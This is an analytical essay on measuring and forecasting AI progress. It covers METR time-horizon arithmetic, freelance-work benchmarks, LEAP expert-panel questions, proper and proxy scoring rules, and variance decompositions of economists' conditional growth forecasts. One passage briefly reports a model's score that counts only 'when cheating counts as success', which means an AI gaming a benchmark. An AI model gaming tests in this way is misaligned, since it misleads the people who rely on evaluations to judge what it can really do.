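The moderate clause raises both the length of the jobs and the share that AI must handle. The second change can easily be the larger one. Rearranging the formula gives the 50% horizon that AI needs in order to reach a success rate p on tasks of length t:

h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/k)

For jobs that take 40 hours, or five working days, AI would need a horizon of 40 hours to satisfy the clause if "almost all" meant only 50%. A careful reader wouldn't call 50% "almost all", but someone who knows METR's headline figure might compare it directly with the scenario's 40 hours. If "almost all" means 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, AI needs a horizon of about 1,480 hours, which is more than eight months of full-time human work. That horizon is 37 times as long, or slightly over five doublings.

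How long five doublings take depends on which trend continues. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. The longer trend, from 2019 through 2025, was a little less than two doublings a year according to Cotra, or about seven months for each. The difference between the two readings is therefore about 21 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. The table starts from Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when AI would satisfy each reading:

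| "Almost all" 40-hour jobs means | Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | September 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 80% | 220 hours | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | 590 hours | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 95% | 1,480 hours | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 99% | 11,200 hours | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

These dates are extrapolations from one uncertain measurement and are useful mainly for comparing the rows. Two respondents could agree that the trend will continue at the slower rate and still disagree about whether AI will satisfy the clause by the end of 2030, because one takes "almost all" to mean 95% and the other takes it to mean 99%. A reader could not tell from their answers that they had interpreted the phrase differently.

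The calculation is also stricter than the clause in one way, because the clause covers jobs of 5 days *or fewer*, including many short jobs that are easier for AI. Suppose the jobs range from 1 to 40 hours and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 hours as between 10 and 20. To succeed at 95% of them overall, AI would need a horizon of about 350 hours, since its near-perfect record on short jobs would make up for more failures on long ones. That is about a quarter of 1,480 hours, and AI would reach it about eight months sooner at the faster rate. A respondent who pictures a typical five-day job will miss this difference, and the clause's wording does nothing to prevent that.

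The result depends heavily on the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons:

| 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | k | Horizon needed for 95% of 40-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 410 hours |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1,220 hours |
| 5.5 (GPT-5) | 0.81 | 1,480 hours |
| 10 | 0.60 | 5,300 hours |

METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, which suggests that the ratio between them has been fairly stable. But GPT-5's ratio may be a poor guide to long jobs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm, so it increased much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between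 3 and 30 minutes.

GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the flat stretch. A single curve fitted across all lengths averages the flat stretch with the steeper part above it, so success at long tasks probably falls faster than a k of 0.81 implies. A steeper curve would bring the requirement for 95% below 1,480 hours. But even if the 50% horizon were only three times the 80% horizon, the requirement for 95% would still be ten times the requirement for 50%, so the ambiguity would shrink but remain large.

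### Half of the jobs or half of the time

"Half of all jobs" can mean that AI has an even chance at every job, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. Both would produce a 50% success rate, so METR's curve can't distinguish them. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

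A client would get different results from repeated attempts in each case. If AI had a 50% chance on every attempt at every job, independent of earlier attempts, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. That would be very useful wherever checking is easy, though five attempts would cost five times as much as one. If AI could do only half of the jobs, five attempts would still complete only half. With GPT-5's pattern, no number of attempts would complete much more than two-thirds.

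The reliability clause supports the reading that counts jobs, because it typically holds AI to a professional's standard, and succeeding only half the time would fall short of that. Together, the two clauses describe AI that can do about half of 8-hour jobs, each about as dependably as a professional. METR's 50% horizon doesn't measure this. Among tasks as long as GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 could reliably complete only about a third.

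We can express the difference in hours if we also assume that the odds of a task being in the dependable group fall with length at the same rate as the odds of success. If a third of tasks at the 50% horizon are dependable, AI needs a horizon of about 19 hours before half of 8-hour jobs are dependable. The central estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, 12 hours, would therefore satisfy the slow clause if the clause refers to the average success rate, but not if it refers to the share of jobs that are dependable.

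Professionals aren't perfectly reliable, however. METR's skilled workers fail some tasks, and freelancers miss deadlines or misunderstand what the client wanted. If experienced freelancers complete 85% of five-day jobs to the client's satisfaction, an AI that does the same is as reliable as they are, and it would be odd to require 95% of it. The scenarios don't give a human success rate, so respondents have to assume one, and those who hire freelancers may assume a lower rate than those who have only read about them.

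### Paid work as a yardstick

Researchers using a test built from real freelance jobs would still have to decide whether "half of all jobs" in the clauses means half of the number of jobs or half of the money paid for them. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, uses 1,488 software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26% of the coding jobs in the public part of the test. SWE-Lancer measures jobs by their price, and they range from $50 repairs to a $32,000 feature, so a model could complete half of the jobs and earn much less than half of the money.

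The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In the first round of testing, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Applied to GPT-5's METR results, the formula gives a success rate of about 21% on tasks of 11.5 hours.

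These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they allow a comparison of two measures of the same model in the same year. GPT-5 appears roughly twelve times as successful on METR's tasks as on Index projects that take people about as long. Some of the gap comes from the kinds of work, since the slow clause concerns software and much of the Index does not. Some probably comes from how success is judged, because a client can reject a project for flaws that no automatic test would detect. Neither measure can therefore settle the software clauses, because the Index is too broad and METR's tasks are too tidy.

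OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much the company's coding agents contribute to AI research. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks connected with inference, the running of trained models. The 46% is lower than the success rate of roughly three-quarters that Opus 4.6's METR horizon of 12 hours implies for tasks of that length, even though OpenAI's results are from months later.

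The gap is much larger at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, for the same models, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Another comparison, using the leading models as of September 2026, implies an 80% horizon for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

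Naam's ratios probably overstate how much METR's measurements would differ from real work. METR had not measured all these models, so Naam converted the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons, and any error in the conversion affects the result. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible for anyone to complete. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible as stated, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore shorten the 80% horizon dramatically but have much less effect on the 50% horizon.

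OpenAI's results fit a much flatter curve than GPT-5's. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, their 50% horizon was slightly over two hours, about eleven times their 80% horizon. Success would then depend less on a task's length and more on something else, such as the kind of work, as the difference between checking training runs and coding for inference also suggests. On such a curve, the agents would complete about a third of 8-hour tasks, less than the slow clause's half. They would need a 50% horizon of more than 5,000 hours to complete 95% of 40-hour tasks, which makes hours a poor way to describe what they can do.

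However, a research task at OpenAI may depend on months of earlier conversations and a large private code base, whereas a client has to explain a freelance job to an outsider. METR's tasks are therefore the better guide to the slow clause. During 2026, AI reached an average success rate of 50% on METR's tasks that take a person 8 hours.

The choice between employees and contractors as the standard also affected results when the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The slow scenario's freelance clause uses the lower standard, so the scenario is easier to reach than a respondent thinking of permanent staff might assume. The moderate clause remains out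 of reach at 95% on every measure here that gives a figure for long jobs, except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol's score when cheating counts as success.

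## Forecasting what a panel will say

Murphy and colleagues ask respondents to forecast how LEAP's panelists will divide when they vote on whether AI progress by the end of 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. The question goes to a vote because no measurement can answer it. Time horizons might settle a few of the clauses about software, but no measure shows how to weigh those clauses against the ones about novels, holiday bookings and plumbing. Researchers can score the forecasts against the vote counts.

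To forecast a panel's vote, respondents have to predict both what AI will be able to do and how several hundred specialists will judge it. A single percentage doesn't show how much each prediction contributed.

### Scoring forecasts against other people's judgments

Forecasting tournaments usually rank or pay people with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. A common one is the quadratic rule. If y is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not:

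Score = 1 − (y − outcome)²

The rule needs an outcome, which can take years to arrive. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, wanted to score forecasts immediately, even on questions such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They replaced the outcome with a proxy, such as an average of everyone's forecasts. The expected score is then:

Expected score = 1 − (y − expected proxy)² − variance of the proxy

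Forecasters can't change the proxy's variance, so they do best by reporting the value they expect the proxy to have. That value is their honest probability of the event only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the event's true probability on average.

Witkowski's team tried this on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average forecast pushed away from 50%, so that an average of 70% became about 84%. When there were few questions, scores against this proxy predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did. A proxy can therefore help identify good forecasters. The test did not examine whether it makes people forecast honestly, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, notes that the method does not fully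 guarantee honesty even in theory.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that divides forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomised experiment, people rewarded this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. Superforecasters then used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. These estimates could not be scored against real outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy that a government adopted.

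Forecasters may settle on an easy answer. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize if they agree. They would win if they all wrote zero, or if they all researched the question and wrote 500 million. Writing zero stops being a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and expects careful research to lead to the same number. People may also hold back what only they know. A forecaster predicting another group's answer should ignore an important article in an obscure language if that group won't have seen it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

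Murphy cited both papers in defence of the LEAP question, but they support it only indirectly, because they score forecasts against other forecasts, made by people who don't know the outcome either. LEAP's voters will have seen the AI of 2030, so their verdict will be better evidence of what happened, but researchers must wait for it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes LEAP as a three-year project, so unless the Forecasting Research Institute extends it, LEAP will end in mid-2028, more than two years before the vote. The institute would then have to reassemble the panel, and the result could depend on who came back.

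### Three different questions

In December 2025, titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up a problem that Yarrow Bouchard had noticed in the LEAP report. It had run together three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will win the panel's vote?
- What share of the panelists will vote "rapid"?

LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. A footnote described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, and the main text reported the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A share and a probability can be very different numbers. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

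In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. The respondent also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" wins is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

More than two-fifths of that figure comes from futures in which the panel is wrong. Even if the panel had only a 10% chance of error in either direction, the figure would be 28%, because there are more slow or moderate futures for it to misjudge than rapid ones.

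The same percentages can also describe how the votes divide. The respondent then believes there is a 23% chance that 90% of panelists will vote "rapid" and a 77% chance that 20% will. No single forecast of the share fits both outcomes, so the best answer depends on the scoring. It is the mean, again 36%, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median, 20%, if the penalty is the absolute error. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, so a respondent with these beliefs should have answered 36% rather than 23%.

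The two figures of 36% come from the same sum but describe different panels. In the first calculation the panel as a whole gets the answer wrong, while in the second some of its members do. A divided panel can still reach the right verdict. If only 20% vote "rapid" when progress is not rapid, the other 80% choose between two scenarios, one of which must get at least 40% and beat it. "Rapid" then wins only when progress really is rapid. The table compares this panel with one that always votes unanimously but is sometimes wrong:

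| What the respondent forecasts | Unanimous panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid | 23% | 23% |
| "Rapid" wins the vote | 36% | 23% |
| Share voting "rapid", squared error | 36% | 36% |
| Share voting "rapid", absolute error | 0% | 20% |

With the divided panel, the expected vote share is 0.2 + 0.7 × the probability of rapid progress, so a probability of 23% gives an expected share of 36%. The two are equal only when the probability is two-thirds. For any other belief, the vote share is a biased proxy and fails the condition that Witkowski and colleagues set.

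Working backwards shows how little the published average reveals about what experts believe:

Belief = (answer − share if not rapid) ÷ (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it is not | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

An expert would think rapid progress much less likely than 23% suggests if they expected many panelists to judge AI too generously, and more likely if they expected many to judge it too harshly. Panelists already disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had reached the slow scenario, so a respondent had good reason to expect a divided vote in 2030 as well.

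All this assumes that respondents answered the question as LEAP asked it. The question and its scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded readers what they were forecasting. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he misread it, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, since the report itself had mixed up the versions. Anyone who entered their own probability of rapid progress gave the number that the report first claimed to have. The published average therefore probably mixes respondents' own probabilities with forecasts of how the panel would vote, in unknown proportions.

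### The correction and the defence

The LEAP team corrected three passages. The report now says the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. The new wording accurately describes the question, but readers can't tell from it which question people had in mind when they answered.

Ezra Karger, LEAP's principal investigator, defended the design in an exchange that titotal describes. He argued that LEAP is partly meant to find out which groups forecast well, and that a plain question about AI progress cannot be scored if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is useless, but he may still know what other experts will say, and researchers can reward him for predicting it accurately.

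The argument about scoring is a good reason to ask about a vote, but Bob's case shows why that shouldn't be the only question. As titotal points out, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks panelists will answer at random. Researchers who want to know what experts expect from AI need to tell these two people apart.

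Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the other results stand. But only a handful of the 18 questions concern AI progress in general, and readers are likely to pick out this one because it comes closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world. A commenter argued in further defence that questions about other people can encourage honesty, which might help with employees of AI companies, who could feel awkward about contradicting their employers' predictions.

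titotal proposed replacing the question with up to three others:

- What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress is rapid in your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? (Respondents would then answer the same question for the other scenarios.)

Asking for a direct probability would have filled the main gap in LEAP's question, but it would have required three more numbers. Comparing those numbers with the chances of winning the vote would also show whether a respondent expects the panel to be biased. The question about agreement is harder to score than titotal suggests, because it depends on what the respondent thinks in 2030, so researchers would have to ask the same person again. That question also leaves out how the dissenting votes would be split.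 To reconstruct the expected vote, a respondent would have to divide the panel among three scenarios in each of three possible worlds, which takes six numbers. Few people would want to do that in a monthly survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked more often for the probability of a definite verdict, but its summaries still tend not to mention that a panel gives the verdict. Karger and colleagues report in their executive summary that economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing", when the economists had given the chance that it would win an expert vote. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, and the institute headed this result "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100". Leaving out the panel is less risky here, because the question defined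 AGI by performance and cost, which leaves voters less to disagree about than a choice between three sketches of the future. However, it seems unlikely that a panel that began as a three-year project will still be voting in the 2090s.

### LEAP and the economists' survey

The economists' survey asked how likely each scenario was to win the vote, and told respondents to consider their uncertainty about both AI capabilities and how much experts might disagree once those capabilities were known. This wording is clearer than LEAP's original question, but the answers still combine a forecast of AI capabilities with a forecast of how voters will judge them.

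The 121 economists and AI professionals in that survey gave slow progress an average of 38%, moderate 47% and rapid 15%. LEAP's experts, answering about vote shares in 2025, had given 28%, 49% and 23%. At first sight LEAP's experts expected considerably faster progress. But some of the gap could come from the change of question, even if both groups held the same beliefs. Take an invented panel that divides as follows:

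| Scenario that really matches best | Vote "slow" | Vote "moderate" | Vote "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Moderate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rapid | 5% | 35% | 60% |

On this panel the best match always wins, so the probability a respondent gives each scenario of winning equals their belief in it. If the 121 experts expected such a panel, their average beliefs in the three scenarios, from slowest to fastest, would be 38%, 47% and 15%, and they should predict average vote shares of 33%, 47% and 20%. The change of question alone would account for about half of the gap between the surveys on slow progress and nearly two-thirds of the gap on rapid progress. It would explain less if the panel were more united. For example, if 70% voted for the best match in every case, and the rest mostly for a neighbouring scenario, the predicted share for "rapid" would be about 18%.

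The difference also matters when combining scenarios into an overall forecast, because the formula requires probabilities. The respondent who gave slow, moderate and rapid progress 40%, 45% and 15% had an overall forecast of 12.5% for high unemployment. With the panel in the table, this person would predict vote shares of about 34%, 46% and 20%. A researcher who mistook those shares for probabilities would calculate a 14.3% chance of high unemployment, even though the respondent's beliefs and conditional forecasts had not changed.

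LEAP's abridged repeat of the economists' survey in February 2026 allows a comparison between closer dates and more similar groups. The table gives the median answers, with the range of the middle half in brackets. "AI experts" are professionals in industry and policy:

| Group | Slow, LEAP | Slow, economists' survey | Rapid, LEAP | Rapid, economists' survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 25% (15–40%) | 40% (17–60%) | 20% (10–30%) | 10% (7–20%) |
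| AI experts | 20% (10–30%) | 30% (17–60%) | 23% (12–30%) | 15% (5–20%) |
| Superforecasters | 26% (15–34%) | 41% (30–66%) | 15% (10–28%) | 10% (5–15%) |
| Public | 28% (20–35%) | 30% (20–60%) | 20% (15–29%) | 19% (5–25%) |

Matching the groups matters because economists made up 57% of the experts in the economists' survey but only 23% of those in the LEAP wave. The gap remains after matching, so the larger share of economists cannot fully explain it. The gap is wide among specialists and superforecasters and small among the public.

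The pattern looks much like the result of asking about vote shares. Someone convinced progress will be slow might give "slow" a 95% chance of winning but only 60% of the votes, so forecasts of shares should vary less from person to person. LEAP's answers for slow progress do vary much less. But an abridged version of the economists' survey would presumably have asked about the winner, as the original did. If so, the change of question cannot explain the gap in this table.

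The matched groups also contain different kinds of people. LEAP recruited leading economists of AI, whereas the economists' survey also invited specialists in growth and technology, and famous economists who need not have studied AI. The economists' survey recruited members of the public from an online research platform, while LEAP's were mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The surveys also differed in timing. The LEAP wave ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, but the economists' survey opened in October 2025, so some of its respondents answered up to four months earlier, when they had seen less capable AI. The difference in respondents or in timing could have raised LEAP's figures for rapid progress.

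LEAP's results over time are a little more informative, since they come from largely the same panel. In 2025 the median expert gave rapid progress 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%. All three figures were the same in February 2026. If LEAP had switched from asking about vote shares to asking about the chance of winning, the answers should have fallen, unless experts had meanwhile come to expect faster progress. Many experts may instead have read both questions as asking how likely rapid progress is, in which case the distinctions between the questions would have had little effect on the answers.

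LEAP could test this within a single wave by asking a random half of its 706 public respondents about the winner and the other half about vote shares. Suppose the public's average answers in the economists' survey reflect people's beliefs, and people expect a panel like the invented one. Asking about shares should then lower the figure for slow progress from 41% to about 34%. Two groups of 353 would be enough to reliably detect a difference that large, even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. If the groups gave the same answers, that would suggest people were ignoring the panel and reporting their own expectations.

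## What respondents assume when told that a scenario has happened

Besides predicting a panel's vote, respondents in the economists' survey forecast the US economy under each scenario, assuming it had happened. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.3% up to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% in the five years to 2025. These forecasts reflect economists' views about the effects of very advanced AI only if the economists pictured the AI that the scenario describes.

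### Growth and work in each scenario

The median forecasts of annual growth in real GDP were:

| Group | Slow, 2030 | Moderate, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Moderate, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
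| Public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Every group expected it to fall furthest under rapid progress:

| Group | Slow, 2030 | Moderate, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Moderate, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
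| AI experts | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would be a quarter larger in 2050 if growth matched the economists' forecasts for rapid progress than if it matched their unconditional forecast of 2.5% a year. Even with rapid progress, the economists expected growth to stay below its 1951–1973 average of about 4.1%, and no group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss. Economists most often explained their caution by saying that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

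The forecast dates may also explain some of the caution. The growth forecast for 2030 covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Respondents were therefore forecasting growth for years in which the systems in the rapid scenario might not exist yet. The 2050 forecast has the opposite problem, since it extends twenty years beyond the scenario.

LEAP's shortened repeat of the survey in February 2026 also included computer scientists. Under rapid progress, their median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 5.0%, compared with 3.0% among LEAP's economists. They expected participation of 50% in 2050, while the economists expected 55%. The computer scientists may have underestimated how slowly economies absorb new technology, or they may have pictured more powerful AI when they read the same text, and the forecasts alone can't show which.

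### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. He thought they differ much less over how fast firms will adopt AI or how easily it can replace people. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and came to the opposite conclusion, using a variance decomposition, which measures how widely the forecasts spread and divides that spread among its sources.

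They started with each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), given once unconditionally and once under rapid progress. For GDP growth, they fitted a normal curve to each set. They had no such ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they merged the two into a single "not rapid" scenario and worked out its curve from the other two. If p is the respondent's probability of rapid progress, the means must satisfy:

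Unconditional mean = p × rapid mean + (1 − p) × not-rapid mean

If someone expects 2.5% growth overall, gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 3.4% growth if it happens, they must expect 2.4% if it doesn't. A similar calculation gives the variance.

The next step works like a lottery. Draw a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. Then draw a forecaster, with better odds for those who considered that scenario more likely, and finally draw a growth rate from that forecaster's curve. The variance of the growth rates from many such draws has four sources. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, their shares were:

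| Source | What varies | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | One person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Different people's average forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios, within forecasters | One person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | The probabilities that different people give the scenarios | 0.3% |

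Most of the variance comes from individual forecasters' own stated uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Different forecasts for the same scenario account for 16.1%, and different views on which scenario will occur account for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of a given scenario. They found the same pattern for participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality, at both dates.

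The method can also produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The difference in their probabilities accounts for 11% of the variance, and the difference in their forecasts for the same scenario accounts for 3%.

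In the real survey, the share for different probabilities is tiny because of how it is calculated:

Variance from different probabilities = (rapid mean − not-rapid mean)² × variance of p

The published shares imply that the two means were about one percentage point apart, and that economists' probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If two economists' probabilities differed by 10 points, their expected growth would differ by only 0.1 points because of that gap. All else equal, the means would have to be about 7 points apart before different probabilities mattered as much as different forecasts for the same scenario. The economists' disagreement about AI therefore matters little largely because they expect rapid progress to have such a small effect on growth. If the text led them to picture AI that was too weak, or if the forecast period ended too early,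 the 0.3% would be too low.

### The same rule applied to different AI

The decomposition treats a difference between two forecasts for one scenario as a disagreement about economics. Suppose two economists use the same rule to predict growth from AI's capability c, measured on an invented scale:

Growth = 2 + 0.5c

Both respondents give rapid progress a 15% chance. When told to assume it, one pictures AI with a capability of 3 and forecasts 3.5% growth, while the other pictures a capability of 6 and forecasts 5%. They agree about economics, and their forecasts differ only because they picture different AI. Yet the decomposition would put all of their disagreement in the category that Karger and colleagues interpret as economic.

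The rapid scenario makes such differences likely because it combines cognitive skills, such as research and coding, with physical ones, such as plumbing. A world with highly capable software but clumsy robots can count as rapid under the best-match instruction. One economist may picture that world and expect construction and care work to change little, while another may picture robots taking over that work.

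The scenario also has no upper limit. If a capability of 3 is just enough for progress to count as rapid, the first economist may expect AI to barely reach that level, and the second may expect it to go well beyond. Both have understood the text but disagree about the future of AI, which is the kind of disagreement Cunningham had in mind.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have assumed quite different capabilities under the same label, and that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. But they think the effect was small, because the written explanations showed a fairly consistent pattern. Respondents who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive skills and slower progress in robotics.

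This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that people tended to depart from the text in the same direction, but not how far. Someone who pictures a capability of 6 and believes that the text describes it would not report departing from the text. If many economists assumed weaker robots than the scenario describes, their median of 3.3% is a forecast for a less advanced scenario than readers of the survey will think.

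Some of the explanations also describe very different worlds. According to Karger and colleagues, some economists thought rapid progress might bring social collapse or war. Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, because it is unclear whether it would include an economy in outer space, and others thought the United States might no longer exist.

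Still, differences in how economists picture rapid AI progress cannot account for most of the 16.1%, because only 5.6 points of it come from forecasts under rapid progress. The other 10.5 come from the scenario that merges slow and moderate progress. Some of that portion may also reflect disagreement about AI, since some economists expect slow progress and others moderate. The effect is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. If the weight that economists put on slow rather than moderate progress has a standard deviation of 30 points, this disagreement makes up about 1.5% of the total variance.

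If, as an extreme case, every difference between forecasts under rapid progress came from different pictures of AI, disagreement about AI would account for about 7.4% of the variance (5.6 + 0.3 + 1.5) and other disagreement for 9.0%. Some of that 9.0% could come from different pictures of slow or moderate progress, but those scenarios leave less room for interpretation. Karger and colleagues are therefore probably right that disagreement about AI is not the main source of variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030, though the margin could be far smaller than 16.1 to 0.3.

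But the remaining disagreement is not necessarily about the effects of highly capable AI either, because economists also disagree about immigration, ageing and trade. For example, one economist might forecast 1.5% growth under slow progress and 2.8% under rapid progress, while another forecasts 2.5% and 3.8%. Both think that moving from slow to rapid progress would add 1.3 points, and they differ only in their general optimism. The decomposition would still count this as a one-point disagreement in each scenario. Subtracting each person's slow-progress forecast from their rapid-progress forecast would remove the difference in general optimism and show how much people disagree about AI's effects.

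The conclusion is weakest for 2050, although Karger and colleagues emphasise long-run outcomes in their abstract. Disagreement among forecasts for the same scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050, compared with 11.6% for 2030. One economist may think that slow progress up to 2030 means slow progress for decades, while another may expect AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2035. The decomposition counts their difference as a disagreement about economics because the scenarios fix AI's capabilities only for 2030.

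A simpler comparison also gives Karger and colleagues some support. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher unconditional growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. Karger and colleagues note that the economist Daron Acemoglu's scepticism is partly compatible with Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's optimism, because all three apply similar economic mechanisms to very different AI. Karger and colleagues also say their sample may not include the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. Differences over AI could well explain more of the disagreement between economists and the heads of AI companies than of the disagreement among economists.

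### What a condition implies about the rest of the world

A conditional forecast also reflects whatever else tends to be true when the condition is true. In Alexander's election example, voters might elect Democrats in 2026 because the economy is already doing badly, and the bad economy might then continue into 2027. A forecaster could correctly expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, without believing that their victory would cause it.

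The same can happen with AI, because rapid progress is more likely in a world with plenty of investment, cheap energy and no war that cuts off the supply of chips. Suppose that good and bad conditions for investment are equally likely, and that good conditions add one percentage point to growth. Rapid progress has a 25% chance in good conditions and a 5% chance in bad ones. Conditions are then good in 83% of the futures with rapid progress and 44% of the others. Average growth would therefore be about 0.4 points higher in the futures with rapid progress, even if AI contributed nothing.

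Respondents could also interpret the instruction to assume rapid progress in two ways. Some may ask what kind of world would produce such progress, and forecast growth in that world. Others may take the world they already expect and add better AI. Only the second approach estimates AI's effect. Two people who have the same beliefs could give different answers if they chose different approaches.

This matters for one of the survey's best-known results, that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. The economists expected the labor force participation rate, which was 62% in February 2026, to fall by 7 points under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. Karger and colleagues attributed the 4.2-point difference to AI and applied it to about 270 million people aged 16 and over. This gives roughly 11 million, which they rounded down.

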